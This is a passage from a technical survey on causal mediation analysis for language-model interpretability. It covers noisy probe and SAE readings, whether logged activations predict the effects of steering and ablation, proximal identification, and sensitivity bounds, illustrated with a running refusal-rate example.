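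### Noisy controls and mislabelled exposures

The variables an analyst adjusts for can also contain errors. Miles, Valeri and Coull (2024), in *Measurement Error-Robust Causal Inference via Constructed Instrumental Variables*, explain that adjusting for a noisy measurement of a confounder leaves the estimate biased towards its unadjusted value. In the worked example with the variance of e equal to 1 in both groups, regression gives 0.5 without adjustment and 1 with U known exactly. If the analyst adjusts for a reading of U with a reliability of 0.5, half of U's variance remains uncontrolled. The slope is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67, so the adjustment removes only a third of the bias. A reliability of 0.8 gives a slope of 0.83 and removes two thirds.

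A probe score for hostile tone or a handful of topic clusters is a noisy control of this kind. Similarly, if a shared upstream feature L does not interact with M, a perfect measurement of L identifies the NIE, but a noisy one leaves some of L's influence in the estimated effect of M.

Error in the exposure can make the NIE too large. In simulations reported in *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, random error in the mediator led conventional methods to understate the mediated effect, while random error in the exposure led them to overstate it. Miles and colleagues explain that the exposure acts as a confounder of the mediator in the regression of the outcome on both, so when the exposure is measured with error, the regression attributes some of its direct effect to the mediator.

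Researchers who write their own prompts know the exposure exactly, but in a log of real requests, another model or a keyword list may have to label it. Suppose half of requests mention a weapon and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. The true exposure raises the outcome by 1, entirely through the direct path. It also raises a feature M by 1, but M has no effect on the outcome. M has a variance of 0.1 when the true exposure is held fixed. Within each labelled group, the true exposure has a variance of 0.09, so a regression of the outcome on the label and M gives M a slope of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.1) = 0.47. The labelled groups differ in M by 0.8, so the estimated NIE is 0.38, although the true NIE is zero. This error arises because M tracks the true exposure more closely than the label does.

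### What corrections require

If the error is classical and its variance is known, the analyst can multiply the regression slope by Var(R | A) / [Var(R | A) − Var(ε)]. In the worked example this raises the slope from 0.45 to 0.62, which removes the attenuation but not the confounding by U. Ting extends the idea to neural networks by estimating the true inputs and the network's weights together. This method needs the error variances of both inputs and outputs, and works best when the errors are smaller than about half the range of the data. Both corrections require an error variance, which probes and SAEs do not come with.

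For an on–off feature, the equivalent is a known miss rate. If the latent misses 15% of cases at random and gives no false alarms, dividing the observed 68% by 0.85 recovers the true frequency of 80%, and the same kind of correction recovers the refusal rates. When the miss rate is unknown, an analyst can try several. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* describes a study in which Jackson and colleagues examined how much certain medical events explained differences in deaths between users of different antipsychotic drugs. They assumed that their records captured between 25% and 75% of the events, with separate rates for patients who survived and those who died. For some events, the share of the effect explained by the event grew as the assumed capture rate fell. The rate among survivors seemed to matter more, so assuming one rate for everyone could have misled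 them. An analyst studying a latent would likewise let the miss rate differ between refused and answered requests.

Repeated measurement avoids the need for a known variance. If two readings R₁ and R₂ have independent errors, their covariance within an exposure group equals the variance of M, and

θ = Cov(R₂, Y | A) / Cov(R₂, R₁ | A)

when there is no confounding by U. Running the model again does not provide a second reading, since it gives the same activations. A second probe or dictionary does, but it will probably share some of the first one's mistakes. Suppose M has a variance of 1 and each reading has an error variance of 1, of which 0.6 is common to both. The formula then gives 1/1.6, or 0.63 of the true effect, compared with 0.5 from a single reading. Two probes trained on the same labels will both learn to use punctuation if it predicts those labels, and two SAEs may both absorb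 rifles into a more specific latent. Probes trained on separately collected data, with different incidental patterns, come closer to satisfying the assumption.

Validation data, a subset of cases in which the analyst knows both the reading and the true value, would be better still. They can reveal errors that depend on the exposure or the outcome, provided the subset includes cases that differ in these variables. But labels describe the text, while M is the model's internal representation of it, and a model may not represent what a human annotator sees. The labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a widely used data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the official label for 25% of them. On those sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text matched the majority judgment much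 more often than an ordinary probe trained on the official labels did. An analyst who used the official labels for validation would have counted many of the latent's correct readings as errors.

Miles and colleagues correct for measurement error in confounders and exposures without extra data by constructing an instrument from variables that are known exactly. Suppose the average hostility of requests rises and then falls with their length, while length itself has only a straight-line effect on the output. The square of the length then helps predict hostility, is unrelated to errors in the hostility score, and has no other effect on the output, so it can serve as an instrument in place of an accurate measurement of hostility. This method requires a correct outcome model. If length also has a curved effect of its own, the analysis will attribute that effect to hostility.

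## Whether recorded activations predict the effects of interventions

An analyst who can read every latent without error may still be unable to predict the effect of editing one. Researchers often make this prediction implicitly when they search a log for latents that correlate with a behaviour, then ablate those latents or steer with them (add a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation). Guo and colleagues studied when this prediction is justified and how large its errors are in practice.

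### The first-order effect of an edit

Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) the output it computes from them and Δ(H) the change that an intervention makes to H. For steering, Δ is the same on every prompt. For ablation, it is minus the latent's own contribution, so it varies between prompts. Guo and colleagues define the *intervention attribution* as

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient, ∇F(H), lists how fast the output changes with each activation. The attribution is therefore the average effect the edit would have if the output kept changing at its initial rate. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives the whole gradient at once, so one pass per prompt is enough to compute the attributions of thousands of latents.

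The attribution α approximates the indirect effects defined earlier. If the edit moves a latent from its baseline value to its active value in the baseline prompt, α approximates the PIE. If the edit moves the latent from its active value to its baseline value in the active prompt, −α approximates the NIE.

### What a log leaves open

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and a log contains two prompts, one with activations (0, 0) and output 0, and the other with activations (1, 0) and output 1. The function F = x₁ + t·x₂ fits this log for every value of t. Steering by one unit along the second coordinate changes the output by t, so the log doesn't determine the effect of steering.

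The general proof described earlier extends this ambiguity to any edit whose average has a component outside the directions in which the recorded activations differ. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the median share of a steering edit's length outside these directions was over 99.9% in every model. They compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, which can differ in at most ten directions, while the activations had thousands of dimensions. The figure describes these small groups, and a larger log would cover more directions.

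Even if the recorded activations covered every direction, they would not be enough to predict the effects of interventions if F can be nonlinear. For example, the functions x and x³ agree at −1 and 1, but at both points the slope of x is 1 and the slope of x³ is 3.

The proof assumes that if some function is a possible F, so is the same function plus any linear term. A limit on curvature does not rule this out, because a linear term has no curvature. Nor does assuming that F is a sum of separate functions of each coordinate, because adding a linear term gives another such sum. The ambiguity disappears if F has a known additive form such as

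F = c + θ₁z₁ + … + θₖzₖ

where the z's are a known list of latents and nothing else in the activation affects the output. If no latent on the list is a linear combination of the others in the log, regression recovers every θ. The effect of an edit is then the sum of each θ times the change in its latent.

This solution requires strong assumptions. We cannot use the log to test the claim that nothing else matters, because the claim concerns directions along which the logged activations may never vary. The solution also requires the SAE's reconstruction error to have no effect on the output. If we allow each latent to have a curved effect, even ideal data determine the curve only over the range of values in the log, and steering often goes beyond that range.

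The earlier methods for recorded data avoid the problem by assuming consistency, which means that setting a mediator to a value is equivalent to observing it at that value. Adding a vector to the residual stream may violate this assumption, because a natural change in a feature usually comes with changes in many other coordinates.

### Three reasons a probe can be wrong

To predict the effect of an edit from a log, an analyst can regress the output on a latent's score and multiply the slope by the average change that the edit makes in the score. Call this prediction ρ. Guo and colleagues prove that

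ρ − α = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance of edit and gradient

Each term has a small example in which the other two terms are zero. The full effects in the table come from applying each edit and recomputing the output.

| Activation | Output | Edit | ρ | α | Full effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Curvature |
| (x, x) | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variable |
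| 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Covariance |

In the curvature example, the straight line through the two recorded points has a slope of 1, but the function is steeper at both points.

In the omitted-variable example, two coordinates always have the same value and the model uses only the second. Across prompts, a one-unit difference in the first coordinate goes with a one-unit difference in the output, so the probe predicts an effect of 1, but editing the first coordinate alone doesn't change the output. We can't tell from the log which coordinate the model uses, because F = x₁ and F = x₂ fit it equally well.

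The prediction of 1 would be correct for an edit that changed both copies. If the mediator is the concept that both coordinates represent, the regression gives its correct effect, and the mistake is to apply that result to one coordinate. This can easily happen with SAEs, because splitting and absorption spread a concept over several latents.

In the covariance example, the ablation sets x to zero, which changes x only on the prompt where it is 2. The output is also more sensitive to x on that prompt, so multiplying the average edit by the average gradient omits the covariance between them. The resulting error can be large for latents that rarely activate. The covariance was larger than the product of the averages for between 17% and 52% of the latents that Guo and colleagues ablated, depending on the model.

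In this last example, the probe predicts the full effect exactly, while the attribution is twice that effect. An exact gradient describes only small changes, and ablation may not be small.

### How large the errors are

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others, using the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. They fitted probes only within groups that had the same task, answer and prompt length, because a probe fitted across groups would mostly reflect differences between answers and lengths.

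For latents chosen by a feature-importance method called FDFI, the median attribution of a steering edit was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Noise in small groups can inflate probe coefficients, but a simulation in which each true coefficient equalled the attribution gave median ratios of 6.7% to 22.6%, above the observed ratio in every model. Noise therefore does not explain the whole gap between attribution and coefficient. The evidence for individual latents is weaker, since tests ruled out a gap of zero for 227 of the 756 pairs of latent and task.

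The attribution predicted the effects of very small steering steps almost perfectly, but this mainly checks the calculation, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step. Ablating single latents is a better test. Among ablations that changed the output, gradients predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases and probes in 17% to 35%.

The probes did worse than guessing because they read only the final token position. If a latent was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which counted as an error. Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to averages over all positions, which removed nearly all of the zero predictions. The sign of the prediction still disagreed with the attribution for 16% to 54% of pairs, and the predictions were typically several times too large.

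Gradients become unreliable as edits grow. When the steering amount equaled a latent's highest recorded activation, the attribution was wrong by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected pairs. At five times that amount, it was wrong by more than half its own size for 65% to 74% of them.

Guo and colleagues used several methods to choose sets of up to ten latents, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. Attribution's sets also changed the output more than FDFI's in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero.

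Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch in a probe for whether Gemma-2-9B would answer "True" or "False" when instructed to deceive. They ranked SAE latents by how closely their directions matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the output was to them. The top latents in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating latents near the top of both rankings changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of latents that ranked high only on similarity to the probe and 1% for random latents. On held-out statements, the difference between the first two groups was smaller, at 12.2% and 8.5%.

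The comparison is biased towards the shared latents because the team used gradients to select them. Comparing two ways of selecting latents for the probe is more informative. Ablating 16 latents selected by both direction and activation changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that best matched the probe's direction. A latent can match the probe's direction closely but almost never activate, so ablating it removes almost nothing. Recorded activations can therefore help researchers find influential latents, even if they can't determine those latents' effects.

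A log of activations alone does not contain gradients, but an operator could also store the gradients of a chosen output when the model runs. Analysts could later use them to compute the attribution of any small edit for that output, even if the operator had deleted the prompts.

### Whether the effect is specific to the feature

Even when an edit changes the output, the change may have little to do with what the feature is supposed to represent. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested this for a direction that represents how authoritative a claim sounds. The prompts made false claims in different ways, such as "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". The exposure is the wording, and the outcome is whether the model answers with the colour in the prompt or the true colour.

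They estimated the direction from other prompts in which the claim was true, by subtracting the mean activation for low-authority wording from the mean for high-authority wording. They then swapped the values along this direction between matched prompts, at eight layers in turn. Inserting the high-authority value into a low-authority prompt gives the PIE, and the reverse swap gives the NIE. Their main measure is

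gap closure = (PIE + NIE) / total effect

The shares of the effect that passed through the direction in the two swaps added up to 68% for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B. A mediator that carried the entire effect in both swaps would score 200%, so the average share was half of each figure, or 34%, 28% and 15%. Shih and colleagues call this average the mediation index.

Swapping along random directions had almost no effect. A stricter control used random directions that followed the natural variation of the activations. Swapping along the authority direction had a clearly larger effect than these controls in Qwen, but in Llama its effect was only 1.2 times that of the best control, and in OLMo the difference was marginal.

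Shih and colleagues then added directions to see whether authority occupies more than one dimension. In Qwen, on questions about objects they had not used to fit the directions, the mediation index rose from 0.326 with one direction to 0.691 with two, 0.755 with three and 0.836 with four. These would be impressive results without the controls:

- The team shuffled the authority labels and fitted new directions, 99 times. Two directions from shuffled labels did at least as well as the real two in all 99 draws, and four did at least as well as the real four in 66.
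- The team kept the original authority direction and replaced the others with random mixtures from the same four-dimensional space. With two directions, the real set's effect fell below the 95th percentile of these controls, so the real second direction did not stand out from the random ones.

The extra directions affect the answer, but the experiment gives no reason to think they represent authority. Swapping more dimensions transfers more of everything that differs between two prompts, so the share of the effect transferred tends to rise regardless of what those dimensions represent.

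Controls differ in how much they rule out. A random direction of the same length tests whether any edit of that size would have the same effect. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering a Qwen model from English to Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random direction. But the random baseline is not always near zero. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a random direction and a hand-built one each produced the intended answer in 58.3% of cases, while a learned direction reached 88.3%. Training can find any direction that changes answers, so a stricter comparison would train the control in the same way with shuffled labels.

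*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared its directions with three controls: random directions of the same length, directions fitted to shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions had a clear effect on the target behaviour, while the controls had almost none. The paper still does not treat the directions as unique representations of the behaviours.

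For SAE latents, a fair control must also match how often and how strongly the latents activate, since ablating an inactive latent does nothing. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) did this for 26 latents associated with a model correcting itself after steering. Ablating them reduced the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating matched random latents gave a rate of 4.2%, not significantly above the original. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) compared groups of latents that matched physical quantities with 999 random groups of equal size and energy. It concludes that such a test can show that the chosen latents matter more than others, but not that the network computes the physical quantity.

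Researchers can also check whether an edit leaves unrelated outputs unchanged. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) ablated latents in two models trained on gene activity in single cells. In one model, ablating the median latent changed predictions for the genes in its label 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. In the other, the ratio was 0.98, so the labels did not predict which genes would be most affected.

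### Steering a feature and using it

A feature can pass all of these controls and still have little effect on the model's normal behaviour. Steering often gives a feature a value that no ordinary prompt produces, and later layers may respond to that value in ways they never would otherwise.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether recorded activations predict the effects of interventions, using two published SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Steering with the latent for unfamiliar names raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting this latent at the name itself to about the 95th percentile of its ordinary activations raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Setting it there to the much higher value reached during steering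 raised the share by 12 points.

Che and Li then exchanged natural values between matched questions about known and unknown names. "Installation" inserts the unknown name's value into the question about the known name, and "removal" does the reverse. Their effects, as shares of the total effect, are the PIE and the NIE respectively. Che and Li also tested class-mean directions for the distinction between known and unknown names, and a set of 147 latents for subject–verb agreement in a small model, Pythia-70M.

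| Feature | Installation (PIE) | Removal (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar-name latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Familiar-name latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | −0.82 |
| Agreement latents, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The confidence intervals for the PIE and NIE of the two single latents all include zero. The comparison used only 148 pairs of questions, so these latents may still have a modest effect, but it would be far smaller than the steering results suggest. The test can give a high score when a feature does carry the behaviour, as it did for the agreement latents.

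Che and Li call the installation share "sufficiency" and treat the effect of removal as evidence of "use". These labels need care because the Llama direction's value is nearly enough to make the model decline, yet removing the direction has little effect. The model may not use the direction on ordinary prompts, or it may use it alongside other components that carry the same information. To help separate these cases, Che and Li edited an earlier layer and then restored the feature to its natural value. This reversed 26% of the damage for the Llama direction and 88% for the agreement latents. They count either a large removal effect or a large reversal as evidence of use, since redundancy can hide a removal effect and a missing partner component can hide a reversal.

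The results also depend on how the experimenter writes the value into the model. Changing the agreement latents through the SAE's decoder gave an installation share of 0.95. An alternative edit produced latents closer to the requested values when the SAE re-encoded the activation, but its share was 0.80. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's latents, so setting the latents more accurately does not guarantee a more natural activation.

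Whether a feature is necessary can also depend on the choice of sparse autoencoder (SAE). Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to a single word. Ablating them lowered the model's logit for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But with one family of SAEs, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, which suggests that other parts of the activation carried the same information.

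Steering that changes the output therefore shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that the model relies on it. Exchanging natural values comes much closer to testing reliance because it measures the NIE and PIE. As with any patch, though, the resulting activation may be unnatural.

### How often papers state their assumptions

Claims about a feature's role would be easier to judge if researchers stated the assumptions behind them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that they rarely do so in interpretability papers. None of the ten well-known papers they examined had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five used a measure of performance, such as the effect of an ablation, in place of an argument that the proposed mechanism was the cause, and three more did so in part.

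Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers. They again found no section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted performance for identification, depending on how the team resolved disagreements. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which cannot show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the ten-paper audit is the only real evidence on that point. Agreement was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

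Some of the assumptions that Lin and Liu want papers to state are necessary only for stronger claims. For activation patching, they list the assumptions that the chosen components include every causal pathway and that patching does not activate a dormant pathway. An experimenter can compute the effect of a patch directly without either assumption. A paper needs them when it claims to have found the complete mechanism, or the one the model normally uses.

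They propose that researchers say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect, list the assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge that this could become a formality. To be useful, a statement must be specific enough to be wrong, such as "the feature's effect on refusal is the same whether or not the request mentions a novel", which a researcher with access to the model can check by patching.

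## What can be identified when effects do not add up

Suppose the check fails, as in the earlier example where a feature raises the refusal rate for weapon requests by 0.3 if they don't mention a novel but by 0.1 if they do. An analyst who has no record of which requests mention novels can't get the NIE from the mediation formula, but can study a different effect, look for substitutes for the missing variable, or settle for a range of possible values for the NIE. A researcher with access to the model can instead measure the interactions directly.

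### Leaving the exposure as it was

Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, define an effect that changes the mediator but leaves each unit's exposure as it was. They call it the population intervention indirect effect (PIIE):

PIIE = E[Y] − E[Y(A, M(a*))]

Here A is the unit's actual exposure. In the refusal example, the PIIE is the actual refusal rate minus the rate if the feature took its baseline value in every request. Requests without a weapon already have the baseline value, so only weapon requests contribute. For an exposure that is present or absent, the PIIE is therefore the mean indirect effect among exposed units multiplied by the share of units exposed.

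The second mean can be calculated from a log:

E[Y(A, M(a*))] = Σₐ P(A = a) Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] · P(M = m | A = a*)

where the first sum runs over all exposure levels.

This formula works even if the unmeasured confounder W interacts with the mediator. The NIE involves the outcomes that would occur if every unit had the exposure, including units that never had it and that have a different mix of W. The PIIE uses each unit's outcome only at the exposure it really had, so the observed averages already contain the right mix. Fulcher and colleagues (2018) point out that the data therefore identify E[Y(A, M(a*))] itself, but not the two means in the NIE.

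Suppose 10% of requests mention a weapon, and 30% of those also mention a novel. Mentioning the weapon raises the share of these weapon requests with the feature on from 30% to 80%, a difference of 0.5. The feature's average effect in weapon requests is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24, so the PIIE is 0.10 × 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.012. This means the feature's response to weapons causes 1.2 refusals per 100 requests. The formula gives this answer even if the log doesn't record which requests mention a novel, but the answer depends on the mix of requests in the log. If weapon requests became twice as common and nothing else changed, the PIIE would double.

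The other conditions still apply. W may affect the mediator only through the exposure, no unmeasured variable may confound the mediator with the exposure or the outcome, and cross-world independence must hold within each exposure group. The direct effect is still confounded.

The formula is the same as in Pearl's front-door criterion, which identifies a total effect despite confounding of exposure and outcome. The front-door criterion requires the whole effect to pass through the mediator, so that Y(A, M(a*)) equals Y(a*). The PIIE doesn't require this, and a transformer could hardly satisfy it, because only the whole residual stream at one layer has no route around it. Any property of the prompt that affects the output must also affect that stream, so W would have to lie outside the model. For example, human graders might have been stricter in months when weapon requests were more common.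 Even then, the formula requires the same mediator values to occur with and without the exposure, and two different prompts will almost never produce the same residual stream.

Cross-world independence remains hard to defend. Bai, Cui and Sun (2025), in *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions*, describe a way to avoid this assumption, which they credit to Wen and colleagues. In a study of chronic pain, opioid prescriptions and death, researchers can study the effect of the doctor's perception of the pain instead of the pain itself. The two always match in the data, but a policy could require doctors to disregard pain when prescribing. The same formula then predicts the result of that policy without a cross-world assumption. Path patching makes a similar separation in a network.

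### Two readings of a hidden variable

Proximal methods keep the original question but need two imperfect measurements, called proxies, of whatever is hidden. The hidden variable may be the mediator itself. Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, prove that two readings R₁ and R₂ of the mediator M can identify the NIE if nothing unmeasured confounds the exposure, mediator and outcome, and if:

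- among units with the same A and M, R₂ is independent of the outcome
- among units with the same M, R₁ is independent of both A and R₂

These conditions are looser than the assumptions of classical measurement error. They allow the errors in R₂ to depend on the exposure and the errors in R₁ to be related to the outcome. They also allow the exposure to interact with the mediator.

The analyst looks for a bridge function h, which assigns a number to each value of R₁ so that, among exposed units,

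E[h(R₁) | A = a, R₂] = E[Y | A = a, R₂]

The mean of h(R₁) among baseline units then equals E[Y(a, M(a*))].

In the original refusal example, the NIE was 0.20, but a latent that randomly missed the feature 15% of the time gave an estimate of about 0.11. Suppose a second latent has the same miss rate and its misses are unrelated to those of the first. Among weapon requests, the log shows:

| | Second latent active | Second latent silent |
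|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Share with first latent active | 0.85 | 0.32 |

The two columns give two equations:

0.85 · h(1) + 0.15 · h(0) = 0.90

0.32 · h(1) + 0.68 · h(0) = 0.65

The solution is h(1) = 0.97 and h(0) = 0.50. The first latent is active on 25.5% of harmless requests, so E[Y(a, M(a*))] is 0.255 × 0.97 + 0.745 × 0.50 = 0.62. The refusal rate for weapon requests is 0.82, so the analyst gets the correct NIE, 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20, without knowing either miss rate.

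If the second latent were unrelated to the feature, the two equations would be identical and could not determine h. The general requirement, called completeness, is roughly that the proxies must vary enough to reflect all the variation in the hidden variable. If the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the hidden variable, so an on–off latent can't be a proxy for a feature with three levels. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) does not assume completeness and derives a range of possible effects.

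Proximal estimates can also be imprecise. In simulations by Ghassami and colleagues with 8,000 units, the average length of the 95% confidence interval was 0.189 when every variable was one-dimensional, and 1.372 with a two-dimensional mediator, two-dimensional proxies and five covariates.

### Whether two probes can be the two readings

Two probes or two SAEs will probably share some of their mistakes. Suppose that each latent still misses the feature 15% of the time, but two thirds of its misses are shared with the other. The equations become

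0.94 · h(1) + 0.06 · h(0) = 0.90

0.125 · h(1) + 0.875 · h(0) = 0.65

and the estimated NIE is 0.13. If the latents share every miss, the estimate returns to 0.11 and the second latent has added nothing. The equations have a solution in every case, so solving them doesn't reveal the problem.

Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, studied a closely parallel case in which language models infer a patient's unrecorded condition from clinical notes. They prove that two proxies inferred from the same text violate the independence condition, because anything else in the text can influence both. In a synthetic test with a true effect of 1.3, inferring both proxies from one text gave a bias of 0.130 with one classifier and 0.107 with two. Using separate texts reduced the bias to 0.004 and 0.043, respectively. Adding a second classifier to the single-text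 setup reduced bias far less than adding a second text, which suggests that training another probe on the same activations would also help little.

As a safeguard, Chen and colleagues stop the analysis if the odds ratio between the two proxies is too high. They set the limit at 2 but let the analyst choose another. A limit of 2 would not suit accurate latents. Among the weapon requests in the example, the odds ratio is about 12 even when the misses are independent, and about 112 when two thirds are shared. An analyst who didn't know how accurate the latents were could not tell whether 12 was too high.

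Separate texts are easier to find when the hidden variable is a confounder, such as a user's hostility. One proxy could be the tone of a message the user sent in another conversation, which can't affect the feature or the output because the model never sees it. The other could be the tone of the text after the noun where the analyst reads the feature. That text may affect the output but can't affect the feature. These proxies work only if hostility and the measured characteristics explain all the association between the two texts and any association between the later text and the mention of a weapon.

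### Proxies for confounders

Dukes, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Proximal mediation analysis*, give three ways to identify natural direct and indirect effects with such proxies. Bai, Cui and Sun do the same for the PIIE when an unmeasured variable affects the exposure, mediator and outcome. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) extends the front-door method to similar cases. Unlike GENIUS, these methods allow for a confounder that changes the mediator's effect, but they require valid proxies.

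Two results from 2026 deal with consequences of the exposure that confound the mediator and outcome. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, assume that the analyst has measured the recanting witness L but not a variable U that affects A, L, M and Y. They identify the effect along A→M→Y with the rest of the system in its active state:

E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, L(a), M(a*, L(a)))]

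For example, prenatal care might prevent premature births by preventing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, but earlier analyses found that care appeared to increase premature births through pre-eclampsia. One possible explanation is that care persuades women to stop smoking and that withdrawal makes pre-eclampsia worse. The path-specific effect leaves out the route through smoking. Exposure to violence or racism, which birth records don't contain, might affect prenatal care, smoking, pre-eclampsia and premature birth.

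One proxy must be independent of A, L and M among units with the same U. The other must be independent of L, M, Y and the first proxy among units with the same A and U. The method also assumes cross-world independence at each level of U. In a transformer, a tone score computed from text the model processes will often fail the second proxy's condition, because the wording that produces the score can influence both the features and the output.

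*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (Zhang, Shan and Li, 2026) allows the recanting witness to be unmeasured, which is closer to the usual situation in a network, and uses two proxies for it. The paper identifies interventional effects, which replace the mediator with a random draw and so do not require cross-world independence. Both proxies may respond to the exposure, and one may affect the mediator, but that proxy must be independent of the outcome given the exposure, the mediator and the hidden witness. The other proxy must be independent of the mediator given the exposure and the hidden witness.

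Under these conditions, a probe on an early layer could be a proxy for an unmeasured violence feature only if the model doesn't otherwise use whatever causes the probe's errors. If the probe also responds to profanity, the residual stream can carry information about profanity to the output without passing through M, which breaks the first condition. Completeness is also an obstacle, because a prompt usually has many properties that affect both a feature and the output, and two scores can't represent them all.

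### Accepting a range

An analyst without valid proxies can still limit how far a confounder could have moved the estimate. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, consider a variable U that affects the mediator and outcome but is independent of the exposure. U may be of any type and interact with anything. The analyst has to put upper limits on two ratios:

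- The outcome ratio, r₁, is the highest probability of the outcome at any level of U divided by the lowest, among exposed units with the same mediator value.
- The exposure ratio, r₂, is the largest factor by which any level of U is more common among exposed units than among baseline units with the same mediator value.

The exposure ratio can exceed 1 even if U is independent of the exposure overall. For example, when a harmless request activates a danger feature, something other than a weapon must have caused this, so hostile wording is more likely in that request than in a weapon request that activates the feature.

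The two ratios combine into a bounding factor:

BF = r₁r₂ / (r₁ + r₂ − 1)

In the refusal example, the refusal rate for weapon requests is 0.82 and the mediation formula gives 0.62 for E[Y(a, M(a*))]. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the true value of this quantity is at least 0.62/BF, so the NIE is at most 0.82 − 0.62/BF. In *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding*, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2024) add an upper bound of 0.62 × BF on the true value, where r₂ now compares baseline units with exposed ones.

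If r₁ and r₂ are both at most 1.5, in whichever direction we take r₂, BF is 2.25/2 = 1.125. The NIE is then between 0.82 − 0.62 × 1.125 = 0.12 and 0.82 − 0.62/1.125 = 0.27. Other limits give:

| Limit on both ratios | BF | Range for the NIE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.33 | −0.01 to 0.36 |
| None | – | −0.18 to 0.80 |

The last row uses only the observed frequencies and the assumption that nothing confounds the exposure. By these bounds, a confounder with both ratios just under 2 could account for the whole estimated effect.

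Sjölander and Waernbaum show that tighter bounds are sometimes possible when the mediator is binary. In their numerical example, the true NIE is about 0.11 and the mediation formula gives 0.16. With the correct bounding factors, the earlier method gives an upper bound of 0.47 for the NIE, while theirs puts it between about 0.015 and 0.265. Such large gains are unusual. In a million randomly generated distributions, their lower bound on E[Y(a, M(a*))] was more than 20% closer to the truth in only 4% of cases, and their upper bound in 8%.

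With a network, researchers can choose the limits from evidence. They can measure the outcome ratio by writing their own prompts, patching the feature to a fixed value and varying the tone. They can measure the exposure ratio by recording how often each tone activates the feature with and without a weapon. The resulting bounds apply to a log of similar requests that nobody can rerun. The outcome ratio may be very large if the model almost never refuses polite requests, but BF can't exceed the smaller of the two ratios. So if the exposure ratio is 1.2 in both directions, the NIE is between 0.08 and 0.30, whatever the outcome ratio is.

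Because U must be independent of the exposure, the bounds don't cover upstream features that respond to weapons. In *Interval identification of natural effects in the presence of outcome-related unmeasured confounding*, Doretti and Stanghellini (2024) study a binary mediator and a binary outcome, and make no assumption about unmeasured confounding that involves the outcome. They still require that nothing unmeasured confounds the exposure and mediator, and they use logistic models and a weaker cross-world condition. When unmeasured confounding involves the outcome, even the total effect can only be bounded.

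### Measuring the interaction instead of excluding it

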